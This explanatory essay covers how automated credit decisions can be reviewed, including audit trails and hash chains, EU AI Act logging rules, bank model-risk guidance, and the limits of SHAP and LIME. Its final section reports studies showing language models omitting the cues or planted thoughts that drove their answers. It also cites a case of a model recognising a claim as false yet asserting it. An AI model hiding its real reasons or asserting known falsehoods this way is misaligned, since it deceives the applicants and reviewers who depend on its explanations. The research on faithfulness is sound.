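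Organisations often fail to keep these records because nobody thinks of it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". They also insist that organisations record what actually happens. A lender's manual may tell officers to compare every application with the bank statements, but only the records of individual cases can show whether officers do. But if organisations record everything, reviewers can get lost in the volume.

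Good records could also distinguish honest mistakes from deception, which a letter alone cannot do. For instance, minutes of a meeting about customers' complaints could show whether the lender knew its one-factor letters misled people.

### Someone decided that the system was good enough

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, claims that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is good enough for the job and should have grounds for that decision, such as test results. A reviewer can examine those grounds without following the model's arithmetic. If the system was inadequate, Kroll thinks we should call its use malpractice instead of blaming the technology.

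Kroll would ask a lender about the people responsible for its model: who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the model meets the requirements in practice. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to rate borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothes may well predict income, but wearing nice ones does not make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review should reject the model before it scores any applicants.

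Kroll also wants reviewers to measure what a system does across many cases. Records of all the lender's decisions can show whether it turns down women more often than men with similar finances, which the refused woman's letter cannot. If the lender has kept the exact version of the model and her data, a reviewer can also run her application again with only the sex changed. This would show whether the lender would have approved a man with the same record, without anyone having to explain the model. According to Kroll, developers can make any system reproducible in this way, including one that uses random numbers.

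Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), calls a system traceable if records connect what it did to how people built it and what they built it for. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out, programmers' tools automatically save every version of the code, but programmers record decisions about a system's goals in ad hoc documents at best. Careful tracing from requirements to code is normal only in heavily regulated fields such as medical devices and flight control.

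A fully traceable decision can still have been made for a bad reason. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one definition of traceability, from an international software standard, that requires only that someone can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a test. If the head of credit approved a model because the quarter was ending, a traceable system would show that. Someone else would still have to judge the reason and act on it. Kroll accepts this, and warns that good audit data do not produce accountability when the authorities fail to use them.

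### How an audit trail is built

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) turns these ideas into a technical design. It begins with an invented case in which a bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment logs and emails.

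Their audit trail would collect it in one sequence that covers the chatbot's whole life:

- **Selection.** The bank records which language model it chose, under what licence, for what purpose, and who is responsible for it.
- **Adaptation.** It records the data it used to train the model further, the instructions it wrote, the test results, and who decided that the model was ready.
- **Deployment.** It records which version went live, where, for which customers and with what settings, and who may withdraw it.
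- **Monitoring.** It records later checks, complaints, incidents and repairs.

Most entries come from emitters, small pieces of code that developers attach to the tools they already use. When a training run ends or someone changes a setting, the emitter writes an entry with the time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A reviewer can later use the identifiers to find every entry about one model.

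People add their own decisions to the same sequence. An approval authorises something, such as a launch. A waiver permits a limited exception to a normal control, such as launching before the fairness test is finished, but only until 30 June. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the bank has the right to use certain data. Each entry records who made the decision, their reasons and any conditions. Ordinary engineering logs usually leave these decisions out, which makes it hard for a reviewer to trace a technical change to the person who allowed it.

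The entries go into an append-only store, where software can add entries but should not change or delete old ones. Auditors get an interface for checking that the sequence is intact, comparing two versions of a model, and exporting the entries they need. An industry could also agree on rules for the entries, for example that an approval must come before every launch. A program could then flag any launch without prior approval.

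The bank in the example bought its language model from a provider, which may not want to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider give the bank a signed reference to the relevant entries and a few harmless details, such as the version number. A reviewer could then confirm that the two companies' records are consistent without seeing the provider's secrets.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that the design is practical. Once a developer adds a few lines of code, the program records training runs made with a popular software library. Another component records traffic to and from a running model, and managers enter the details of approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool. The program stores all of these records in one file, and a checking function reports how many entries it examined and where the first inconsistency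 is.

This shows that developers can build such a trail with little extra code. Ojewale and colleagues have not yet shown that the trail helps anyone, because they did not test the program in a working bank or hospital, or give it to auditors with a case to solve. They leave it to future studies to examine how auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether having one changes how organisations behave.

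### Three entries for one refusal

An append-only store is only as trustworthy as the people who run it, so the program also makes changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = \text{GENESIS}$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $\|$ joins two texts, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no previous hash, so the program uses the word GENESIS instead.

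SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. Count A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26, count digits at face value, and add up the entry. Then add seven times the previous hash and keep the last three digits. Start from 0 instead of GENESIS. For the refused woman's application, the lender might have these three entries:

| Entry | Sum | Calculation | Hash |
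|---|---|---|---|
| Lee approves model 2 | 185 | 185 + 7 × 0 = 185 | 185 |
| Model 2 recommends refusal | 242 | 242 + 7 × 185 = 1,537 | 537 |
| Kim accepts refusal | 182 | 182 + 7 × 537 = 3,941 | 941 |

After a complaint, the lender wants to blame the model on Roy, who has left the company, and replaces "Lee" with "Roy" in the first entry. A reviewer who recalculates the sum gets 221, sees 185 in the file, and knows that someone changed the entry. If the lender also changes the first hash to 221, the second hash becomes wrong, because it should now be 789 instead of 537. Correcting the second hash makes the third wrong, because it should then be 705 instead of 941.

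But a lender that controls the whole file can correct all three. The chain then runs 221, 789, 705, and every calculation works. The reviewer can detect this only if they have a copy of the old final hash, 941, stored where the lender cannot access it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service. A lender could also send the latest hash to its regulator every evening, which would reveal nothing about its customers.

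The end of the chain has a similar weakness. If the lender deletes Kim's entry, the last of the three, the first two still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who repeats the calculations can confirm that nobody has cut the trail short, but this works only if the auditor already knows how the trail should end.

In the toy function, "Ali" and "Lee" both add up to 22, so the lender could swap those names without changing any hash. For SHA-256, nobody has published a practical way to find such a substitute.

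Even with SHA-256 and an outside copy, the chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the copy was made, not that they were true. Kim may have accepted the refusal without opening the file, and Lee may have approved the model without reading the test results. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as a phone call in which a manager told Kim to hurry. It also does not prove that Kim was at the keyboard. A digital signature would be better evidence, though a colleague with Kim's password might be able to sign too.

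Hashes can also replace sensitive data. By default, the program stores hashes of the messages to and from a running model instead of their full text. If the lender later produces the woman's application, a reviewer can check that it is the one the model received. But nobody can recover the application from its hash, so if the lender has deleted the original, the reviewer cannot find out what it contained.

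### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and monitoring its operation.

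The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a credit model chooses which events to log, as long as they serve the three purposes.

In *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), the security company FireTail interprets "automatic" to exclude scheduled exports and notes written by a person reviewing outputs. On this reading, a lender could comply with Article 12 without recording who approved its model or why the credit officer agreed with it. The provider must describe the system separately in its technical documentation, but the Act does not require anyone to combine that documentation and the logs into one trail. Article 12 does not mention hashes or any other way to detect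 tampering.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for operators. If the lender runs the model on the provider's computers, the two companies should agree in their contract who controls the logs, because otherwise each may assume the other is keeping them.

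A legal dispute can last much longer than six months. The EU's highest court decided the case of CK, the Austrian woman who could not get a phone contract, more than five years after a national court first ruled that she was owed a better explanation. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to show. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" could justify a longer period for credit decisions, but data protection law also limits how long companies may keep personal data. Banks must keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so their retention period will often depend on that law.

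These duties begin on the Act's postponed dates, which for credit scoring means December 2027, as the annotated text of *Article 12* confirms.

### The unfinished logging standards

Article 12 does not specify what a log entry should look like. Two technical standards meant to fill that gap are being developed. The first is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. According to a summary of the ISO/IEC (2025) draft, it sets requirements for logging and a common model for the information in log entries, for use with a risk management system. European standards bodies are writing the other, prEN 18229-1, whose draft appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

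Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither standard was finished. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, has since listed the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its *Artificial intelligence* page, though it still describes the version for adoption in Europe as a final draft. The summary of the 2025 draft gave June 2027 as the planned date for European publication. That would leave lenders and their suppliers about six months to adapt before the logging duties begin.

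### How banks review their own models

Large American banks have practised something close to reviewability since 2011, when their regulators issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. A bank that follows the guidance keeps a list of its models and has people who did not build a model look for flaws in it. These internal reviewers see the code, the data and the test results, which outsiders rarely see.

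On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a new document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its central idea, "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They normally validate a model before its first use, in three ways:

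- They assess the design, including the main assumptions and the choice of data.
- They compare the model's predictions with what later happened.
- They keep monitoring it as customers, products and markets change.

The Federal Reserve mentions measures of interpretability as one practical way to assess a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. A bank can therefore approve a model that nobody can fully explain, provided the bank has tested it well and knows where it fails. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, with tighter limits, and this would appear in an audit trail as a waiver.

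The lender's own rule might fall outside the guidance. If a manager simply decided that borrowers need a job and savings, it is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it, which the regulators do not count as a model. If an analyst derived the same rule from repayment data, it probably is a model, though applicants could not tell the difference.

The guidance also has limited force. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies involved, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its release.

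A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The bank's credit model would therefore be covered, but not the mortgage chatbot in Ojewale and colleagues' example. Banks are told to use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies were planning in April to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

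The regulators define model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences. A letter that misleads a refused applicant may cost the bank nothing, so an internal reviewer who follows the guidance closely could confirm that the model predicts defaults well and never read the letters, unless someone also asks whether the letters comply with credit law.

### Records of what agents do

Agents need fuller records than credit models do because they act as well as advise. An agent working for the lender might download the woman's bank statements, query a credit bureau, fill in her file and recommend a refusal. If it downloaded the wrong person's statements, a log containing only the final recommendation would not show the mistake.

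Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report the results of a meeting of AI researchers, companies and government institutes in May 2026. A companion report on agents includes auditability among its ten principles. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during a task and afterwards. The report divides the work between several parties:

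- The agent's developer builds logging that captures its inputs, the tools it used, the results and its reasoning traces, including plans it rejected. The developer also gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The operator adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts.
- Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent.

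A separate principle requires each agent to have its own identity, so that the log records which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. An agent using the credit officer's account would leave entries that look like the officer's own work.

Casper and Mindermann describe regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates the EU's requirements, since Article 12 of the AI Act explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adds that a reviewer can find out which step caused a result only by rerunning that step with a different action while everything else stays the same, and that the Act does not require records that would allow this. Reasoning traces are not a reliable shortcut, because the agent's own account of why it took a step,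 which they often contain, may be false even if a log preserves it word for word.

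## Whether a short explanation of a complex model can be true

SHAP gives the refused woman −1/2 for her lack of a job and −1/2 for her lack of savings. Both values are correct, but she could easily conclude that enough savings would raise her score halfway to approval. Savings alone would not change her score, because the lender's model gives 0 both to her and to an applicant with savings but no job.

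This happens because the inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Enough savings add a full point for someone with a job and nothing for someone without one. SHAP averages these two effects to get half a point, which is not the actual effect for any applicant.

Very different rules can produce the same averages. The table compares the lender's rule with two others, using the approved applicant with both a job and savings as the reference for all three.

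| Rule | Score with neither | Score with savings only | Score with both | Her SHAP values (job, savings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Half a point for each | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If either savings or a job were enough, saving money would get her the loan. She cannot tell from her SHAP values whether it would. The values do exclude some rules, since a model that used only savings would give her −1 for savings and 0 for the job.

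The half-point rule is additive, meaning it adds up a separate contribution from each input. Günther and colleagues (2026) explain that each SHAP value depends only on its own feature if and only if the model is additive. In that case, a reader can take the values literally. The lender's model is not additive, so the same lack of savings is worth −1/2 for the woman and −1 for her neighbour, who has a job.

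A complex model may still be roughly additive among similar people. Suppose that in such a group, each feature's SHAP value has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ among people with the same value of that feature. Günther and colleagues proved that an additive model then matches the complex one in that group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features and a variance of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, a fairly loose guarantee for scores between 0 and 1.

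### What makes an explanation informative

Complex models can also treat very similar people differently. In one of the heart disease examples in the 2026 paper, age had a positive SHAP value for some of a patient's 50 closest neighbours and a negative one for others, even when they were almost the same age. If a model can vary this much between similar patients, a reader can learn little about the next patient from an explanation of one patient's score.

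Günther and colleagues made this idea precise in their 2025 paper. Suppose a reader knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees, and knows the score it gave to one applicant, $x_0$. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models in the class that give $x_0$ this score, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also fit the explanation. Then draw $n$ other people at random and call them $S$. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

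$$\Pr_{S \sim P^n}\Bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\Bigr) > 0$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of applicants, and $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of all combinations of scores that models in $\mathcal{F}$ could give to the people in $S$. The condition requires some chance that the explanation rules out at least one combination of scores that was possible before. This is a low standard, because an explanation meets it even if it determines the scores only in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant.

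Günther and colleagues proved that common explanations fail to meet even this standard when the class of models is rich enough. They assume that inputs vary continuously and that applicants' profiles can fall anywhere in the possible range. They also assume the SHAP values are exact, so computing them more accurately would not help.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
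|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree at most $K$ questions deep |
| Gradient (the slope of the score at $x_0$) | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree at most $K$ questions deep |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of these classes | Any of these classes |

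For gradients, the condition in the last column requires constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for all profiles $x$ and $y$,

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| < \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le \beta \|x - y\|$$

A limit on the slope alone is not enough, because the slope could still change abruptly near the point where someone measured it. The same problem applies to LIME, since its coefficients are a variant of the gradient.

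The proof for SHAP uses the fact that the woman's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for profiles that share at least one exact value with hers, such as her income to the last fraction of a cent. When inputs vary continuously, the chance that a randomly drawn applicant shares such a value is zero. A deep enough tree can therefore put each of the $n$ other applicants in a tiny box that contains no profile sharing a value with hers, and give each box any score. Adjusting scores elsewhere can keep the average the same. Her score and SHAP values then stay the same whatever scores the other applicants get.

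This construction fails if the tree's depth has a known limit. A tree three questions deep has at most eight endpoints. If all eight are needed to fit the scores of the woman and the people in the sample, none can be adjusted to produce the required SHAP values as well, so the explanation excludes some combinations.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a consumer group with the SHAP values of 10,000 refused applicants still could not use those values to conclude anything with certainty about anyone else. Removing interactions is not enough either, because SHAP values are also uninformative about additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

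### What the theorem does not rule out

An uninformative explanation can still be true, because it may correctly describe one decision regardless of what the model does in other cases. Günther and colleagues accept that such an explanation can also help with debugging and exploring data.

The theorem also addresses only what a reader can conclude with certainty. A reader who thinks a lender is unlikely to use a very jagged model could reasonably learn something from SHAP values, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future work. They also restrict their results to tabular data, so the theorem does not apply to language models.

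Every real decision tree has a limited depth, but this is of little help to an applicant who doesn't know the limit, and may not help much even if they do. A tree 20 questions deep can have 1,048,576 endpoints, and the proof's guarantee that the explanation excludes something applies only to samples of about that size.

The nearest counterfactual is an exception because it gives information about a whole region. If it is the nearest, the model must reject every profile closer to the applicant. In the loan example, the nearest approved profile has both a job and savings, which implies that neither would be enough alone. Her SHAP values did not show this. However, programs that search for counterfactuals usually find a close one without proving that it is the closest.

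Information about stability can make the other explanations informative as well. The boxes on an Explanation Card do this for counterfactuals. For SHAP, the lender can specify a group $U$ of similar applicants and a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ for each feature, and guarantee that

$$|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j \quad\text{for all } x \text{ in } U$$

Because SHAP values add up to the score, no score in the group can differ from $x_0$'s by more than the sum of the tolerances. With five features and a tolerance of 0.02 for each, every score in the group is within 0.1 of the applicant's. Günther and colleagues proved in the 2026 paper that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative if the tolerances are small enough and there is some chance of an applicant falling in the group. The applicant still cannot learn from the guarantee what savings alone would achieve.

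### Different reasons on different runs

Lenders rarely have exact SHAP values, and the approximations can change from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a neural network, trained on German credit records, that predicted an unfavourable outcome for one applicant with high confidence. On one run, the three main reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On another run, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

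To find out how common this is, Hwang and colleagues explained each case five times, with a new background sample of 100 people on each run. For their neural network, the usual top feature came first in about 96–97% of runs on the German credit records and a set of diabetes records, but in only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset. On that dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing the background people more carefully reduced this to 32.0%.

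Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several features have SHAP values of similar size. The SHAP values hardly changed by the usual measure of distance, so a lender that checked only those values could believe its explanations were stable while the reasons in its letters kept changing. The lender also couldn't rely on explanations just because the model was confident, since for several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

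Replacing the background sample with a few cluster averages made SHAP much more consistent. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features then differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data in 78–90% of comparisons. The lender would get the same reasons on every run, but they would be based on a different comparison group.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found less variation when explaining a random forest's income predictions for 120 people from US census data. As a share of all attributions, LIME's value for age varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's. Yet for the typical person, the top three features stayed the same with both methods. Hwang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so the two results are compatible.

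Patel also replaced exact ages with three broad age bands, without retraining the model. With bands of equal width, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94%, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally did between runs. The top three features again usually stayed the same. A letter that lists the main factors may therefore remain accurate after a change that would make it false to say that age contributed 40%.

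Lenders that use decision trees can avoid random variation in their explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for such models, ten times on the same input and found no variation. But replacing the model can still change the reasons, as it did in the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief. Across 20 datasets, the 2026 paper found that 76.8% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% shared none.

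### Different reasons from different methods

SHAP and LIME can disagree about a single decision even when neither makes a mistake. The neighbour has a job but no savings. Compared with the approved applicant, he gets a SHAP value of −1 for his savings and 0 for his job, because the approved applicant has a job too. If LIME uses the same weights as it did for the woman, it gives a coefficient of 2/3 to savings and 1/3 to the job, because some of its altered copies lose the job. A letter that said "your job played no part" would be true by SHAP's measure but false by LIME's.

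In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, compared how LIME and SHAP ranked features for a model as a whole. Their top ten lists had eight features in common, but in quite different orders. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh with SHAP.

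Disagreement about the order of features matters because a lender has room to list only a few reasons. A mistake about whether a feature helps or hurts an applicant would be worse, because acting on it could lower her chances. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME identified the right top features in most cases on two datasets, but neither was always right about how changing those features would affect the output.

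### The cost of exact SHAP values

Exact calculation would remove the random variation, but the obvious method requires scoring each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ inputs. The table assumes one reference applicant and a computer that runs the model 1,000 times a second.

| Inputs | Subsets | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |
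| 47 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,500 years |

Balfaqih and Arief's freight models had 47 inputs. If a language model reads a 300-word letter and each word counts as an input, the number of subsets of those inputs has 91 digits.

Exact Shapley values can be computed much faster for some models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, the time needed grows only moderately with size. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single reference applicant, the version the Wells Fargo researchers proposed for credit notices. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, describe it as NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. However, they found that exact values become practical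 for networks with two-valued weights and signals if the layers have a fixed width.

A lender that wants exact SHAP values can therefore get them by choosing a suitable model. It would still have to deal with interactions, which were a problem even though the woman's values of −1/2 were exact.

### Can language models meet financial regulators' demands?

Guo and colleagues argue in a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, that current explanation methods cannot meet the legal requirements for financial systems built on language models. They compare the methods with six sets of rules from the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements. They cite the amount of computation exact SHAP requires, the instability of LIME, and evidence that language models generate inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. They call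 the situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either much better methods or limits on where firms can use these models.

A regulator can demand a true reason without demanding exact Shapley values, so the difficulty of computing exact SHAP proves less than has been suggested. Many financial supervisors also accept that explanations have limits. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes explainability as a matter of degree. It would let firms use complex models that perform better, provided there are adequate safeguards. The paper also summarises international guidance for insurance supervisors. This guidance allows complex systems accompanied by SHAP or LIME if firms recognise the limits of these tools, and recommends guardrails and human oversight where that is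 not enough.

But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also support part of the argument when they write that a strict requirement to explain how a model reached its result may be impossible to apply sensibly to models with billions of parameters. Some rules are strict, such as one in the United Arab Emirates that a bank must not consider a bought-in model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. A bank that rents a language model could hardly claim to understand it fully.

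Guo and colleagues' argument is most convincing for letters to consumers. American credit law requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and a safeguard elsewhere in the bank does not correct a wrong reason in the letter. If a language model read an applicant's whole file and decided on the loan itself, the lender would have no established way to show that its four stated reasons were the principal ones. It is less clear how often language models make credit decisions. Guo and colleagues point out that 72% of British financial firms use AI and that Americans owe more than $5 trillion in consumer credit, but neither figure measures this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that most uses of AI in finance are internal and that firms are cautious about using it for critical decisions.

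### Approximations, groups and simpler models

Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that explanations can be good enough without being exact. *Shapley in Context* (2026) proposes axioms for explaining how language models read financial texts, and concludes from several tasks that people can use Shapley attributions with confidence. Axioms alone cannot justify that confidence, because the woman's misleading values satisfy all the properties that Lundberg and Lee required of SHAP.

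*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence. The program hides different parts of a text, records how the language model's output changes, and fits a set of decision trees to the results. It then extracts the combinations of words or sentences that most affect the output. An earlier program needed about 20,000 runs of the language model to explain a text with 100 parts, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for similar accuracy. On versions of the texts not used to fit the trees, it matched the model's outputs about 15–25% better than a method that gives each part a separate effect.

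This improvement came from including interactions, which supports the criticism of plain SHAP. Butler and colleagues cite earlier tests in which SHAP values predicted a language model's outputs worse than guessing the average every time. Their own explanations need about 200 terms to stay accurate, which may suit an engineer but is far too long for a letter.

Grouping inputs makes explanations shorter and quicker to compute, but less detailed. If a lender treats a 300-word letter as eight paragraphs, there are only 256 subsets to test, so exact values are easy to calculate, but the result shows which paragraph mattered without showing why. Grouping can also hide an interaction inside a single factor. If the lender combined the woman's job and savings into "financial security", the SHAP value would be −1 and nobody would misread it as half a solution, but she wouldn't know what to change.

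Simpler models help because a known limit on depth makes SHAP informative, and an additive model lets people read each value directly. A lender that keeps a complex model can still limit what it claims. Suppose its letter names four factors out of 20. If the rest of the application stays fixed, each of the four can take either the applicant's value or an approved applicant's value, which gives 16 combinations. The lender can run all 16 through the model and see which changes would have led to approval. For the woman, four runs are enough to support the sentence "You need both a stable job and enough savings, and neither is enough alone."

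## Whether language models report the real reasons for their answers

A lender can find out which inputs affect its model's output by changing them and running the model again, but that takes work. Getting an explanation from a language model seems easier, because it can produce one in plain English on request. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the woman's application and bank statements. The language model recommends refusal and adds, "She has no stable job and her savings are too low." The explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if those two facts produced the recommendation.

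### The trace, the summary and the later explanation

Some language models, called reasoning models, write a long text called a reasoning trace before they answer. In the woman's case, the trace might run to several pages, in which the model adds up her deposits, considers whether her last contract was permanent and changes its line of reasoning twice. The model then uses the trace as part of the input for its answer, so the trace can affect the decision.

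Many users see only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, often written by a separate model. Even if the trace mentions everything that affected the answer, the summary may leave out a sentence that a reviewer would need.

A self-explanation is the account a model gives when asked for its reasons. If a credit officer asks a day later, the model writes a new explanation from whatever the lender's software gives it, which may not include the trace.

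Whether users can see a model's reasoning trace depends on the company. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family, whose weights anyone can download, expose their traces. By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had moved to showing summaries of long traces instead of the raw text. Their chatbots will also explain their answers on request, but a lender that rents a model from one of these companies may have no raw trace to put in its files.

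### Planting a reason

Since researchers cannot observe a large model's real reasons, they supply one themselves, in what is called a cue test:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with an added cue, such as a note that the branch manager would refuse this applicant.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggests.
4. They count how many of the model's texts acknowledge the cue.

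If the manager's note turns 40 approvals into refusals and 10 of the traces mention its influence, the disclosure rate is 25%.

The third step is complicated because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change its output. Some of the 40 refusals might have happened without the note, so a careful test repeats each question several times.

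Turpin and colleagues popularized the method in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their step-by-step reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Those models did not produce the long traces of today's reasoning models. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such traces reveal more, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the study found that both models often failed to state what had driven their answers, with disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

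*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The overall disclosure rate was much higher, at 69.7% when judged by a Claude Sonnet model and 82.6% when judged by a combination of keyword patterns and another language model. The two methods differed most on hints that appealed to a user's opinion, by 43 percentage points.

One likely cause is that a text can mention a cue without stating that it affected the answer. A trace might read, "The manager favours refusal. Looking at the finances, her savings are low." A keyword search would count this as disclosure because it mentions the manager, but a stricter judge would not. A company that reports a single disclosure rate should therefore also say how it decided what counts as disclosure.

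Models from every family in *Lie to Me* disclosed hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for lenders, because their files may well contain a colleague's opinion but are unlikely to contain an answer obtained by breaking a rule.

The same study found that traces often showed awareness of a hint that the visible answers left out. It measured this gap only by keyword matching, so the gap's direction is more reliable than its size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests before release, describes a clear example from an honesty test in which the operator's instructions pushed the model to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claim as false in its trace but asserted it anyway, partly because it had judged the request low in harm. A reviewer who saw only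 the answer would not have known that the model had identified the claim as false.

### Whether the trace does any work

A trace could be complete but irrelevant if the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a direct test of this. When the researchers inserted their own sentences into models' traces, for example that the model should avoid Lincoln, the answers reliably changed. Qwen models followed the inserted thoughts almost every time, while DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the more plausible ones.

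The trace therefore matters, at least in such cases. But when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, the models seldom disclosed the planted thought. They disclosed reasonable thoughts more often than extreme ones, which they almost never disclosed on most questions. Even Qwen3-235B, which often disclosed reasonable thoughts, disclosed only 17.9% of the extreme ones.

This result is a strong reason to distrust explanations requested afterwards. If the woman's trace contained an improper ground for refusal, such as her surname, a later explanation would be more likely to cite her savings. That would sound innocent and keep the real reason from her when she most needs to know it.

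Other evidence suggests that part of a trace may have no influence on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work from 2026 in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that some had reached an answer early and kept writing reasoning anyway. This is compatible with the evidence from planted thoughts, because a trace may steer the answer to one question and merely accompany the answer to another, and the two traces can look the same.

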